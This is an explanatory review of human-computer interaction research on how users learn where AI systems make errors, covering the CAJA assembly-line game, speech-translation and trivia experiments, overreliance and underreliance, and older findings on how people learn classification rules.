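# Users' mental models of where AI systems fail, and what model updates do to them

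## What is an AI's error boundary, and what does a user need to know about it?

People who work with an AI system rarely accept everything it produces. They decide which answers to keep and which to redo based partly on where they believe the system goes wrong. Researchers in human-computer interaction call those beliefs a *mental model* of the system. The beliefs concern the system's *error boundary*, the division of all possible inputs into those the AI gets right and those it gets wrong. Researchers study how well users' beliefs match the real boundary, how people form them, whether anyone can teach them, and what happens to them when a developer switches to a newer model that fails on different inputs.

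For example, someone who reads only English might use a machine translation tool to understand a recorded message in French. They can act on the English text as it stands or pay a professional to translate the message again. Paying every time defeats the purpose of the tool, but never paying means sometimes acting on a mistranslation. It makes sense to pay only for the messages that the tool has probably garbled, so the person needs some idea of which those are. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) turned this choice into an experiment in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*. They gave 45 people short French recordings with a machine translation of each sentence, and for each sentence the participants could keep the machine's version or order a professional one. A question-answering program then tried to answer a comprehension question from the finished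 passage. Participants earned up to 12 points for a right answer, less for each sentence they had replaced, and lost 6 points if they overlooked a mistranslation that made the program fail.

In an *AI-advised decision*, the AI recommends an answer and a person accepts or overrides it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, describe this as a repeating cycle. An input arrives, the AI suggests an action (possibly a mistaken one), the person decides, and the environment returns a reward that depends on the decision, the best action, and the resources used, such as time. The total reward over all rounds is the *team performance*. In their running example, a doctor must decide whether to place a patient in a special, costly outpatient programme. A classifier, which is a program that sorts inputs into categories, advises the doctor by predicting whether the patient will be back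 in hospital within 30 days.

### The error boundary and the decision boundary

Bansal and colleagues define the error boundary of an AI h as a function f that takes an input x and the AI's answer h(x) and returns "true" if the answer is correct and "false" if it is not.

The error boundary is different from the *decision boundary*, a standard term in machine learning for the line between inputs that get one answer and inputs that get another. In the hospital, the decision boundary separates the patients the classifier recommends for the programme from those it does not. The error boundary separates the patients it classifies correctly from those it misclassifies. Mistakes lie on both sides of the decision boundary, because the classifier recommends some patients who do not need the programme and leaves out some who do. A doctor could therefore predict every recommendation and still not know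 which ones to override.

Suppose the classifier errs on older patients with high blood pressure and on younger patients with low blood pressure, and is right about everyone else. A doctor could memorise that. Real error boundaries are seldom so tidy, and whether people can learn them depends partly on how simple and clean they are.

For systems that produce text, someone also has to decide what counts as correct. Most flaws in a translation are harmless. Han and colleagues point out that standard quality scores may penalise a minor flaw in style but miss an error that would mislead the reader, so they judged a translation by whether the question-answering program could still find the answer in it. By this standard, the error boundary depends on both the system and what it is used for. A translated sentence with the wrong date is still good enough for a reader who only wants the gist, but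 not for someone who needs the date to catch a train.

### What the user believes

In the simplest version that Bansal and colleagues give, a user's mental model is also a function. It takes the input features that the user can see and returns either "trust" or "do not trust". A richer version would return a probability, and might also take the AI's answer and stated confidence as inputs.

The restriction to visible features matters because the person and the AI often have different information. A doctor may know that a patient is not taking a prescribed medicine, which the electronic record omits, while the classifier may use recent test results and trends that the doctor has not seen. If the classifier's mistakes depend on those results, two patients who look identical to the doctor can fall on opposite sides of the error boundary, and no mental model built from what the doctor sees would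 let the doctor tell them apart.

The term "mental model" is much older and broader than its use here. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman, in *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), used it for people's understanding of a device that lets them predict what it will do. He watched people solve arithmetic problems on pocket calculators and found their understanding of the devices limited and full of gaps. Many had used several calculators and mixed up the features. They pressed the CLEAR button several times before each new problem, even on machines that did not need clearing, because an extra press took less effort than remembering which machine was which. Norman concluded that mental models are usually technically inaccurate and need only be good enough to work with.

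In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) separate *functional* mental models, which cover how to use a system, from *structural* ones, which cover how and why it works. Bansal and colleagues instead distinguish "how does the system work?" from "when does the system err?" and study only the second question. In *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026) reviewed 88 studies of people's mental models of AI systems and found the concept fragmented and the methods diverse. From here on, "mental model" means beliefs about where the AI is right and wrong, unless otherwise noted.

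Knowing how a system works can help a person work out when it will fail, but doesn't guarantee that they will. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) describes an experiment in which 48 people wrote a cover letter with an AI writing assistant that occasionally made ungrammatical suggestions. Participants first read different descriptions of the system. Those who read about its inner workings understood it better and found it more usable, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. Knowledge of a system's workings is more clearly useful when the user's job is to adjust the system. In the study by Kulesza and colleagues, the people whose understanding of a music recommender improved most were also more likely to get it to play what they wanted.

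False beliefs about how a system works can also do harm when the system makes no error. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, give the example of a programmer who wrongly believes that a coding agent cannot read the files named in .gitignore, a list of files that version-control software should skip. The programmer may send confidential data to an outside company even though all the agent's code is correct.

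### Four outcomes

An AI's answer can be right or wrong, and a person can accept or override it. Accepting a right answer or overriding a wrong one is a success. Accepting a wrong answer is *overreliance*, and overriding a right one is *underreliance*.

Both ideas come from research on automation in cockpits, ships and factories. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect or underuse "disuse". Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give cases of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See also distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. A person may trust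 a machine and still leave it switched off because engaging it takes too long. Researchers therefore need to measure overreliance and underreliance by observing what people do, since a questionnaire about trust does not capture either.

How much the sorting of right advice from wrong can add is a matter of arithmetic. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats advice-taking as a problem of signal detection, in which the person first has an answer of their own and then decides whether to switch to the AI's. The accuracy of the team is

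p_H × p_AI + p_H × (1 − p_AI) × (1 − FAR) + (1 − p_H) × p_AI × HR

Here p_H and p_AI are the accuracies of the person and the AI on their own. HR, the hit rate, is how often the person takes the AI's advice when only the AI is right. FAR, the false-alarm rate, is how often the person takes it when only the person is right. The first term covers cases where both are right, the second covers cases where the person correctly keeps their own answer against the AI's advice, and the third covers cases where the person correctly switches to the AI's answer.

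Suppose a person who is right 70% of the time works with an AI that is right 80% of the time. The team is right 80% of the time if the person always defers to the AI, 70% if they never defer, and 75% if they defer at random in half the cases. If the person could always tell right advice from wrong, the team would reach 94%, because it would fail only in the 6% of cases where both are wrong. The 94% figure assumes that their mistakes are independent. If they tend to fail on the same cases, the maximum is lower.

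### The CAJA game

In most real tasks, it is hard to tell whether someone overrode the AI because they knew its weak spots or because they knew the subject. Bansal and colleagues removed the effect of subject knowledge with CAJA, an open-source platform set up as a game. Objects of different shapes, colours and sizes come down an assembly line, and the player decides whether each one is defective. An AI called Marvin recommends an answer, which the player can accept, or the player can press a button marked "Compute" to get the correct answer. After each round, the player sees the result and the money earned.

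The game generates the rule for which objects are defective at random, so a player has no expertise to bring and is not meant to acquire any. The only thing worth learning is when Marvin errs. In one version, for example, Marvin is wrong whenever the object is a small circle. The payoffs imitate a high-stakes decision, in which a mistake costs far more than a success brings in:

| | Marvin is right | Marvin is wrong |
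|---|---|---|
| Player accepts | +$0.04 | −$0.16 (overreliance) |
| Player computes | $0 (underreliance) | $0 |

Bansal and colleagues recruited 25 players for each version of the game through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to filter out people who were not trying, so their averages probably overstate how well the typical player did.

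We can use the payoffs to calculate what a mental model is worth. Suppose 100 objects go by and Marvin is right about 80 of them, including 20 that are small but not circles. The 20 it gets wrong are the small circles, half red and half blue.

| What the player distrusts | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers overridden | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 0 | $0 |
| Small circles | 0 | 0 | $3.20 |
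| Small red circles only | 10 | 0 | $1.60 |
| Everything small | 0 | 20 | $2.40 |

A player who accepts every answer gains 80 × $0.04 = $3.20 and loses 20 × $0.16 = $3.20, and so breaks even. A player with a perfect mental model keeps the gains and avoids the losses. One who has noticed only the red circles misses half the errors and loses $1.60 of those gains. One who distrusts everything small catches every error but passes up 20 correct answers, worth $0.80. Bansal and colleagues call the narrower belief over-fitted and the broader one over-generalised. The broader belief costs less under these payoffs because accepting one wrong answer costs as much as overriding four right ones.

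The same payoffs determine when an answer is worth accepting. If an answer has probability p of being right, accepting it earns on average 0.04p − 0.16(1 − p) dollars, or 0.20p − 0.16. Computing earns zero, so accepting is better only when p exceeds 0.8. If a wrong answer cost only as much as a right one earned, the threshold would be one half. Some overreliance is therefore compatible with good judgement. Accepting an answer that has a 95% chance of being right is a good bet, even though one such answer in twenty will be wrong.

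In this example, Marvin's overall accuracy is exactly at the threshold, so a player who knows only that figure has expected earnings of zero, whatever they choose. In Lee and See's terms, the player's trust is well *calibrated*, meaning that it matches the system's capability, but it lacks *functional specificity*, meaning that it does not distinguish what the system does well from what it does badly. The player would need that specificity to earn any of the $3.20.

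### When the knowledge matters little

A mental model is worth less when errors are rare or carry a small penalty. If Marvin were right about 98 objects in 100, a player who accepted every recommendation would earn $3.60, and a perfect mental model would add only 32 cents. A heavier penalty for each error would increase that gain.

Knowing the error boundary is also worth less when the user can check the output cheaply. Suppose CAJA had a third button that showed, for half a cent, whether Marvin's answer was right. With Marvin right 80% of the time, a player who knew nothing about small circles could press it for all 100 objects, accept the 80 correct answers, compute the other 20, and finish with $2.70. That is more than a player would earn with either of the faulty mental models in the table, and only 50 cents less than with a perfect one. At 3.2 cents a check, the player would earn no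 more than by accepting every answer unchecked.

Fluency in French allows an easy check of this sort, since someone who understands the recording can hear whether the English matches it. Among the participants Han and colleagues gave no extra help, fluent speakers finished with an average of 71 points, against 30 for intermediate speakers and about 40 for those with only basic French. Han and colleagues suggest that the fluent group may have done well from the start without a full mental model of the system. This explanation is plausible but weakly supported, since each group had only five people.

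A quick check helps only if people do it. Anyone writing a cover letter can reread a sentence, yet in *From Use to Oversight* faulty grammar still got into the finished letters. Many decisions made with AI advice can't be checked quickly. Bansal and colleagues note that studying an explanation of the AI's answer can take as long as doing the task from scratch. The doctor using the readmission classifier has to decide now, and will learn whether the prediction was right only when the patient comes back or the 30 days run out. Until then, the doctor can rely only on their own judgement of the patient and their beliefs about where the classifier tends to fail.

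## Does a more accurate picture of the AI's failures improve the team's results?

In CAJA, the payoffs guarantee that a player who knows exactly when Marvin errs will earn more than one who does not. To find out whether more accurate beliefs also improve results for real users, researchers have to measure what a user believes separately from how well the user and the AI do together, and few studies have measured both.

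### Finding out what a user believes

The simplest way to learn what users believe about an AI's failures is to ask them, in interviews, with open-text questions, or by having them think aloud as they work. A written account can reveal a rule that the researcher never thought of. But people sometimes act on a pattern they can't put into words, and someone has to judge whether "it struggles with little round ones" counts as knowing that Marvin fails on small circles. An account collected at the end of a task also leaves out what the user believed halfway through.

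Researchers can instead show the user an item and ask whether the AI will get it right. They can score these predictions against the AI's actual results without interpretation, and pick items that tell two beliefs apart. For instance, a small blue circle distinguishes a player who distrusts all small circles from one who distrusts only the red ones. But the question makes people think about the AI's reliability, which they may not do when busy working. Some studies ask users to predict only the AI's total score on a batch of items, which a user can get right without knowing which items the AI will miss.

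A third method is to ask how much the user would pay to have the AI handle an item. A bid shows how strongly someone holds a belief, and using real money discourages careless answers. But the bid also depends on how well the person thinks they could do the task alone and how much they dislike risk. Someone who offers little for help with a French menu may distrust the AI or may already read French.

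In Han and colleagues' speech-translation experiment, participants made something close to a bid by giving up points for each sentence they sent to a professional. In a passage of four sentences, the first order cut the reward for a right answer from 12 points to 9, while missing a harmful error meant losing 6. If only one sentence is in doubt and it has probability q of containing such an error, leaving it alone earns 12(1 − q) − 6q points on average, and ordering earns 9, so ordering is better whenever q is above one in six. An order therefore shows only that the participant wasn't sure enough that the sentence was right, not that they thought it was wrong.

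Researchers can also infer users' beliefs about the AI from the recommendations they accept and override. When one player of the game CAJA began overriding the AI on small red circles but kept accepting its recommendations on small blue ones, Bansal and colleagues concluded that the player had learned only part of the rule. This method doesn't interrupt users, and it captures the beliefs that guide their decisions. But different beliefs can produce the same choices until the user sees an item on which those beliefs would lead to different choices. Outside a game like CAJA, choices also depend on what the user knows about the subject.

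Bansal and colleagues summarised the choices as *simple regret*, which is how much less a player earned in a round than someone with perfect knowledge of Marvin's errors would have earned. A total regret of 16 cents could come from one case of overreliance or four of underreliance, and these would suggest opposite beliefs about Marvin.

Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, point out that the methods' results are hard to compare because the methods measure different things. For example, a player could fail to describe Marvin's errors but still predict them fairly well and override nearly all of them.

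### Written accounts and scores in CAJA

In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues compared players' game scores with their written accounts of the mistakes made by Marvin, the AI. They labelled each account correct, partially correct, unsure or wrong. Players who gave more accurate accounts tended to score higher.

These players may have scored higher because they used what they knew. Attention could also explain both their scores and their more accurate accounts, since attentive players would be more likely to spot the rule and to avoid careless clicks. Success could also affect what people write. A player who has made money may state a rule with confidence, while one who noticed the same pattern but lost money may write "not sure".

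Players' beliefs about Marvin almost certainly affect their scores, since CAJA players have no subject knowledge to rely on. But we can't tell from the correlation how much of the difference in scores comes from those beliefs. To measure this, an experimenter would have to tell a randomly chosen half of the players when Marvin errs and compare their earnings with the other half's. Even then, the result would apply to a game designed so that only beliefs about Marvin matter.

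### Trivia and speech translation

Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, measured beliefs directly, on a more natural task. In January 2023 they had 203 Mechanical Turk workers answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on the history of art, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and the score of an AI or human partner, and they could earn a bonus for accurate estimates of the partner's score. Two-thirds then saw the true scores. Kelly and colleagues chose language models that did about as well on each topic as the human partners, so any difference between estimates for AI and human partners came from what people expected of an AI.

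Participants who saw no scores expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 questions out of 12, and another person to beat them by only 0.8. Those who saw the scores adjusted their expectations quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. At the end, they still rated the more accurate AIs about 0.6 points above equally accurate people. The study used models chosen to be no better than people at trivia. Current models are far better at trivia, so high expectations of them would be less mistaken.

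Kelly and colleagues tested whether participants learned what the AI was good and bad at, or only how good it was overall. They used *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that explains a score by the difference between a person's ability and the difficulty of the test. In their model, the score a participant expects from the AI depends on the difference between how able the participant thinks it is and how hard they think the questions are for it. One version of the model gave the AI a single ability in each participant's eyes, and the other gave it a separate ability for each of the four topics. They then used both versions to predict estimates that they had held back. On average (a geometric mean), the single-ability version gave the participant's actual estimate a probability of about 16%, and the four-ability version gave it about 18%. Guessing evenly among the 13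 possible scores would give 8%.

Participants formed separate beliefs about each topic, but the improvement was small. They assumed that an AI that was good at one topic would be good at the others, much more than they assumed this of people. After four sets on each topic, their estimates for the topics were still too close together to match the AI's true strengths and weaknesses.

Kelly and colleagues didn't let participants use the AI's answers, so the experiment can't show whether those with better estimates would have made better decisions. Even perfect estimates might not have helped much. A user who knows that an AI gets 8 out of 12 questions about cities right can be more careful with cities than with a topic where it gets 11 right, but still doesn't know which four answers to reject.

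Han and colleagues, by contrast, measured results in detail but inferred participants' beliefs mainly from those results. Each participant worked through 16 passages, and in 11 of them a mistranslation made the question-answering program fail. A third of the participants got no extra help, a third also saw a transcript of the French, and a third saw the translation with suspected errors highlighted.

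For comparison, the last two rows of the table show what a participant could earn with no knowledge. The calculations assume that every passage has four sentences and that each faulty passage has one harmful error.

| | Average points | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No extra help | 46.9 | 64.6% |
| Transcript | 49.8 | 68.0% |
| Highlighted errors | 38.5 | 70.0% |
| Never ordering a translation | −6 | 31% |
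| Ordering two sentences at random in each passage | 30 | 66% |

A participant who ordered half the sentences at random would have answered about as many questions correctly as the real participants did, so accuracy is poor evidence that participants knew where the translations went wrong. Their points are better evidence. All three groups earned more than 30, which means they chose which sentences to order better than chance. The group with highlighted errors had the highest accuracy but the fewest points because people tended to order whatever was highlighted.

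Regret fell during the task among participants with fluent or intermediate French, which Han and colleagues interpret as a sign of improving mental models. It rose among those with basic French, because they ordered more and more sentences to avoid the penalty. Participants improved most on passages with incomplete or unnatural English and passages with noisy or similar-sounding speech. They improved least on passages with rare words or names, which Han and colleagues suggest many were already watching for at the start. Average regret was highest for errors tied to the topic. When asked afterwards what they had learned to look for, participants most often mentioned unnaturally literal translation.

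The participants who improved had plausibly learned where the system fails. They may also have learned how the scoring worked, or that most of the passages contained a harmful error, and either would lower their regret. Han and colleagues did not compare a separate measure of each person's beliefs with their score, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the improvement.

### When users learn how the system works

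Two experiments randomly assigned people to learn how a system works, rather than where it fails. In the first, Kulesza and colleagues gave 62 people an internet radio station called AuPair, which picked songs and let users correct its choices. Everyone got a 15-minute tutorial on the controls. Thirty got another 15 minutes on how AuPair chose songs, including how it judged whether artists were similar from the words people write about them. Participants then used AuPair as they liked for five days.

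Kulesza and colleagues tested understanding with six multiple-choice questions about which action would best achieve some goal, such as getting more music by artists similar to the Beatles. A right answer counted +1 and a wrong one −1, multiplied by a confidence rating from 1 to 4, so totals could range from −24 to +24. The group with the extra tutorial scored higher on both the first and fifth days, and neither group's average changed significantly between them. However, the group without it came to rate its own understanding more highly, from an average of 4.5 out of 7 to 5.25.

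Neither the extra tutorial nor a participant's final level of understanding made a significant difference to how satisfied people were with the music. Participants whose understanding improved most between the two tests were more likely to say that adjusting the station had been worth the effort (p = 0.041), but improvement accounted for only 7% of the variation in their answers. The link between improvement and satisfaction fell just short of significance (p = 0.053).

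This is weak evidence that better understanding leads to better results. Scores on six questions vary by chance, so some of the "improvement" is probably noise. Using the controls may also have improved people's understanding, rather than the other way around. Kulesza and colleagues argue against this because improvement correlated with greater use of the controls in the group with the extra tutorial (0.39) but not in the other group (0.01). With about 30 people in each group, though, the difference between those correlations could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.13 on a standard test).

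In the second experiment, *From Use to Oversight*, 48 people wrote cover letters with an AI assistant. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it worked, for example that a language model produces a set of suggestions and the platform filters them before display. The second group answered an average of 6.1 out of 7 questions about the system correctly, compared with 5.2 for the first.

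The assistant, which ran on GPT-3.5, offered up to five suggestions at a time, and the researchers had it put a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five. The better-informed group's finished letters needed more corrections per word than the other group's, a moderate difference (0.67 standard deviations), although the researchers had expected this group to catch more of the mistakes. Of the suggestions it accepted, 23% contained a mistake, against 15% in the other group. Picking suggestions at random would have given 40%, so both groups were avoiding bad suggestions to some extent.

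This result is tentative. In a pilot with eight people, the difference went the other way, with mistakes in 11% of the suggestions accepted by those who learned how the system worked and in 22% of those accepted by the others. In the main experiment, two-thirds of the group with the shorter video were native English speakers, compared with 42% of the group with the longer one. After the researchers adjusted for native language, the difference in accepted mistakes per word was no longer significant (p = 0.073). The better-informed group's letters were just as good in relevance, flow and tone.

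If the effect is real, *From Use to Oversight* suggests overtrust as a possible reason, since explaining how a system works may make it seem more competent. The mention of filtering might have added to this by implying that something had already checked the suggestions. The longer video may also have tired people more.

These results don't contradict the claim that knowing where an AI fails improves results, because the experiment gave nobody that knowledge. Neither video described where the assistant tended to go wrong. The researchers chose at random which suggestions to spoil, so participants couldn't have worked it out from how the system operates and could find a mistake only by reading the sentence.

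Learning how a system works should help more when its failures follow from its design. *From Use to Oversight* cites research on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic. In that research, drivers who understood the system's logic were better at overriding it when it behaved unsafely. The cover-letter experiment could test directly whether knowing about failures helps by adding a third video. The video would not mention the language model or the filter, but would warn people that two in five suggestions contain a spelling or grammar mistake, usually in the first eight words.

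## Which patterns of error can people learn?

A writing assistant whose mistakes usually fall in the first eight words of a suggestion would be easy to work with once someone pointed this out. Other systems' failures take a paragraph to describe, or fit no description. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal and colleagues name three properties that should make an AI's failures easier or harder to learn. They varied each one in CAJA, the assembly-line game they built for *Updates in Human-AI Teams*.

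### Parsimony, stochasticity and dimensionality

*Parsimony* is how simply a person could describe the error boundary. To measure it, Bansal and colleagues write the description as groups of conditions, with "and" inside each group and "or" between groups:

The AI errs when (A and B) or (C and D) or …

Logicians call this *disjunctive normal form*. Each letter stands for a *literal*, which pairs a feature with a value, such as "size = small". Each group in brackets is a *conjunction*, so "small and circle" is one conjunction with two literals. The rule for the hospital classifier, "older with high blood pressure, or younger with low blood pressure", has two conjunctions with two literals each. A description becomes less parsimonious as it gains conjunctions and literals. A real error boundary could take any shape, such as a curve on a chart of age against blood pressure, but Bansal and colleagues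 chose this form because it let them add complexity one piece at a time.

*Stochasticity* is how far the errors depart from the rule. It has two parameters, the probability of an error when an input fits the rule and the probability when it doesn't. With values of (1, 0), the boundary is clean, and the AI fails on every input that fits the rule and on no others. With (0.85, 0), the AI fails on only 85% of the inputs that fit the rule, but its errors are still *one-sided* because it never fails on other inputs. With (0.85, 0.15), the errors are *two-sided* because the AI also fails on 15% of the other inputs.

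Bansal and colleagues give three sources of stochasticity in errors, one of which is generalisation. Developers often prefer a simple model that gets some cases near its decision boundary wrong, because a model that fits every past case tends to do worse on new ones. The simple model's errors may follow no clear rule.

Another source is features that the user can't see. Suppose that 20 of every 100 objects are small circles and another 20 are small objects of other shapes. Marvin always fails on the small circles, but the screen shows only size and colour, so the player sees Marvin fail on about half the small objects, apparently at random. The player's best policy is to compute all 40, which earns $2.40 instead of the $3.20 possible if the screen also showed shape.

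The last source is chance in the outcome itself. Two patients may have identical records, but only one returns to hospital, because of a fall nobody could have predicted. Language models add a source missing from this list, which was written for classifiers. They usually choose each word partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer once and a wrong one the next time.

*Dimensionality* is the number of features that describe each input. It is a property of the task rather than the error boundary, but it affects how hard the boundary is to find. If every feature has two values, three features give 8 kinds of object and six give 64. The number of possible rules with one conjunction and two literals rises from 12 to 60, and the number of ways to divide the objects into successes and failures rises from 256 to about 18 quintillion. Extra features may make an AI more accurate while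 giving its user more possible causes of an error to consider.

### Simple and complex rules in CAJA

Bansal and colleagues first compared a rule with one conjunction, such as "red and square", with a rule that had two, such as "red and square, or small and circle". Some features are easier to notice than others, so the researchers gave different players equivalent rules built from different features, for example "blue and circle" in place of "red and square". Players earned more when the rule had one conjunction. Scores also generally fell as the number of visible features rose from three to six.

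Another result fits the definition of parsimony less well. For a given number of features, players earned more when a single conjunction had more literals, even though each extra literal makes the rule longer. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors becoming more specific. Suppose there are eight kinds of object and Marvin fails in 20 rounds out of 100. If it fails on all circles, each of the four kinds of circle accounts for about 5 failures. If it fails only on small red circles, all 20 failures involve identical objects, and a player can remember that one object without working out a rule.

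This explanation assumes that Marvin was equally accurate under both rules. Bansal and colleagues imply this by concluding that systems with exactly the same accuracy can lead to different team performance. But if all eight kinds of object came up equally often, Marvin would fail in half the rounds under the rule "circle" and in one-eighth under "small red circle". A player who learned nothing and accepted everything would then lose 6 cents a round on average under the shorter rule and gain 1.5 cents under the longer one.

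The comparison between one conjunction and two has a similar complication. "Red and square" covers two of the eight kinds of object, and "red and square, or small and circle" covers four. If Marvin was equally accurate in both versions, players facing two conjunctions saw about half as many examples of each. They may have earned less because the rule was more complex or because they had less evidence for each part of it.

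### Errors on both sides of the rule

Bansal and colleagues then made Marvin's errors less regular. The table shows the calculated payout for each version of the game, assuming that 20 in every 100 objects fit the rule.

| Chance of error inside and outside the rule | Average gain from accepting inside the rule | Average gain from accepting outside the rule | Marvin's errors per 100 objects | Earnings with perfect knowledge of the rule |
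|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | −16 cents | +4 cents | 20 | $3.20 |
| 0.85 and 0 | −13 cents | +4 cents | 17 | $3.20 |
| 0.7 and 0 | −10 cents | +4 cents | 14 | $3.20 |
| 0.85 and 0.15 | −13 cents | +1 cent | 29 | $0.80 |

In the versions with one-sided errors, the share of players who made the best choice rose to 100% during the game. With two-sided errors, it stayed close to 50%. Bansal and colleagues conclude that players found it hard to learn the boundary when errors fell on both sides.

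The payoffs could also explain this. Outside the rule, a player who accepts has an 85% chance of gaining 4 cents and a 15% chance of losing 16, for an average gain of 1 cent. Over 100 rounds, someone who knew the rule perfectly would earn only 80 cents more than someone who always pressed "Compute", and would lose 16 cents about 12 times. With clean errors, the same player would earn $3.20 more and have no losses. A cautious player might therefore learn the rule and still compute nearly everything, and the researchers would count many of those choices as mistakes.

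A player would also need a long time to discover that accepting pays at all. The result of accepting an object outside the rule has a standard deviation of about 7 cents per round, so a player would need roughly 200 such rounds before an average gain of 1 cent stood two standard errors above zero. In addition, 12 of Marvin's 29 errors fall outside the rule, so any one error is a poor clue to the rule.

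One possible correction is to divide each player's score by the maximum possible score. This adjusts for the lower maximum in the two-sided game, since 40 of 80 cents and $1.60 of $3.20 both become 50%. But mistakes still cost relatively more in that game. A player who accepts 90% of the objects outside the rule and 10% of those inside it earns 72 × 4 − 2 × 16 = 256 cents with clean errors, or 80% of the maximum. With two-sided errors, the same choices earn 72 × 1 − 2 × 13 = 46 cents, or 57.5%.

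The result also depends on what "best possible" means. If the perfectly informed player in Bansal and colleagues' measure of regret knows the outcome of every round, that player accepts all 71 right answers in the two-sided game and earns $2.84. A player who knows only the rule would earn 28% of that. Adjusting the results afterward also can't change how little the players could gain during the game.

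Raising the payoff for accepting a right answer from 4 cents to about 7.5 would give a better test, because the average gain outside the rule in the two-sided game would return to 4 cents. If players still chose correctly only half the time, the irregular errors would be a more convincing explanation. The researchers could also ask players to predict Marvin's errors, since a player who avoids a poor bet might still predict them well.

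The one-sided versions are more informative because accepting an object outside the rule always earned the full 4 cents. Players eventually learned these rules despite the exceptions, but Bansal and colleagues see signs of difficulty at (0.7, 0), where fewer than half the players trusted Marvin in many rounds in which it was right. Some of that distrust may have been good judgement. Marvin gets 30% of the objects inside the rule right in that version, but a player who knows the rule should still compute those, because accepting them loses 10 cents on average.

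### Weaknesses of the CAJA experiments

Bansal and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring quarter of the 25 workers in each condition, which left only about 19 per condition. They report averages and trends without significance tests. Some of the workers they removed may have tried hard but failed to find the rule, and this should happen more often when the rule is difficult. The true gap between easy and hard rules could therefore be larger than the one they found. A separate attention check would have let them exclude careless workers without excluding those who struggled.

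The choice of Mechanical Turk may matter too. *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research* reports attempts to repeat classic psychology experiments with workers on the platform. Several well-known effects in attention and perception replicated, but some of the first learning experiments did not match the laboratory results. In one category-learning experiment, 56 people dropped out, and seven who finished admitted to using pen and paper. Notes would help in CAJA as well. Bansal and colleagues suggest that users might cope with a slightly more complex error boundary if they had a scratchpad that recorded the AI's past errors.

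CAJA is also an artificial task. A few clearly visible features describe every object, and the player has no reason to expect Marvin to fail on one kind more than another. Real users have such expectations. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an AI's errors contradict those expectations. They showed 577 US adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. Each participant saw one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

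People who had seen one failure bid 27 cents on average, compared with 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. The researchers expected failures on simple diagrams to lower bids more than failures on complex ones, but the difference was about 1 cent and not statistically significant.

To explain this, Anthis and colleagues distinguish the *alignment* of an AI's abilities with what users expect from the *clarity* with which users perceive those abilities. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else, but people rely on it easily because they know what it does. In the diagram experiment, "fails on the simplest" and "fails on the most complex" were about equally easy to notice, so the patterns differed in alignment but probably not in clarity. The experiment doesn't show whether a more complex pattern would have discouraged people from using the AI, and Anthis and colleagues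 call for research that varies how easily people can learn the pattern. The main comparisons also used average bids, which can't show whether participants learned to bid less for the kind of diagram the AI had failed on.

### Older research on learning rules

Psychologists studied a very similar problem long before CAJA. In 1961, Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins tested how easily people learn to sort eight objects into two groups of four. The objects differed in three features with two values each. *Comparing methods of category learning* explains that there are only six basic ways to make such a division. The table gives an example of each, using CAJA's shapes, sizes and colours.

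| Type | Objects in one of the groups | Usual difficulty | Feldman's complexity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Circles | Easiest | 1 |
| II | Small circles and large squares | Second easiest | 4 |
| III | Red squares and small circles | Middle | 6 |
| IV | Objects with at least two of the properties small, red and circular | Middle | 6 |
| V | All circles except the large blue one, plus the large blue square | Middle | 6 |
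| VI | Objects with exactly one or all three of the properties small, red and circular | Hardest | 10 |

The scores come from *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (Feldman, 2000). *Boolean complexity* is the number of literals in the shortest formula that describes a group. For instance, if all objects are red or blue, "small and red, or small and blue" shortens to "small", which has a complexity of 1. By this measure, the belief that Marvin fails on "small red circles and small blue circles" is no more complex than the belief that Marvin fails on "small circles", even though the first wording has two conjunctions.

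Feldman tested how well people learn 41 kinds of rule. He showed them drawings of amoebas whose nuclei differed in size, shape, shading and number. Participants saw every member and non-member of an invented species together on one screen for a fixed time, usually 10 to 20 seconds, and then classified the amoebas one by one. They made more mistakes on more complex rules, and did better when the species had fewer members than non-members. These two effects together accounted for about half the variation in accuracy.

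People learn smaller groups more easily, and Feldman used this to explain why they usually find "and" rules easier to learn than "or" rules. If objects are small or large and circles or squares, "small and circle" picks out one of the four combinations, while "small or circle" picks out every combination except large squares. Both rules separate one combination from the other three, so they are equally complex, but "small or circle" picks out the larger group. If people learn error boundaries in the same way, a user whose AI fails on everything small or circular might find it easier to remember that the AI is right only about large squares.

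Complexity matches difficulty less closely than Feldman's scores for the six types suggest. He shortened the formulas with approximate methods, which don't always find the shortest one. He scored Type III at 6, but "red and square, or small and circle" is a Type III rule with only four literals. Type III is therefore as complex as Type II, which people find easier. This correction is unlikely to change the general trend across 41 rules.

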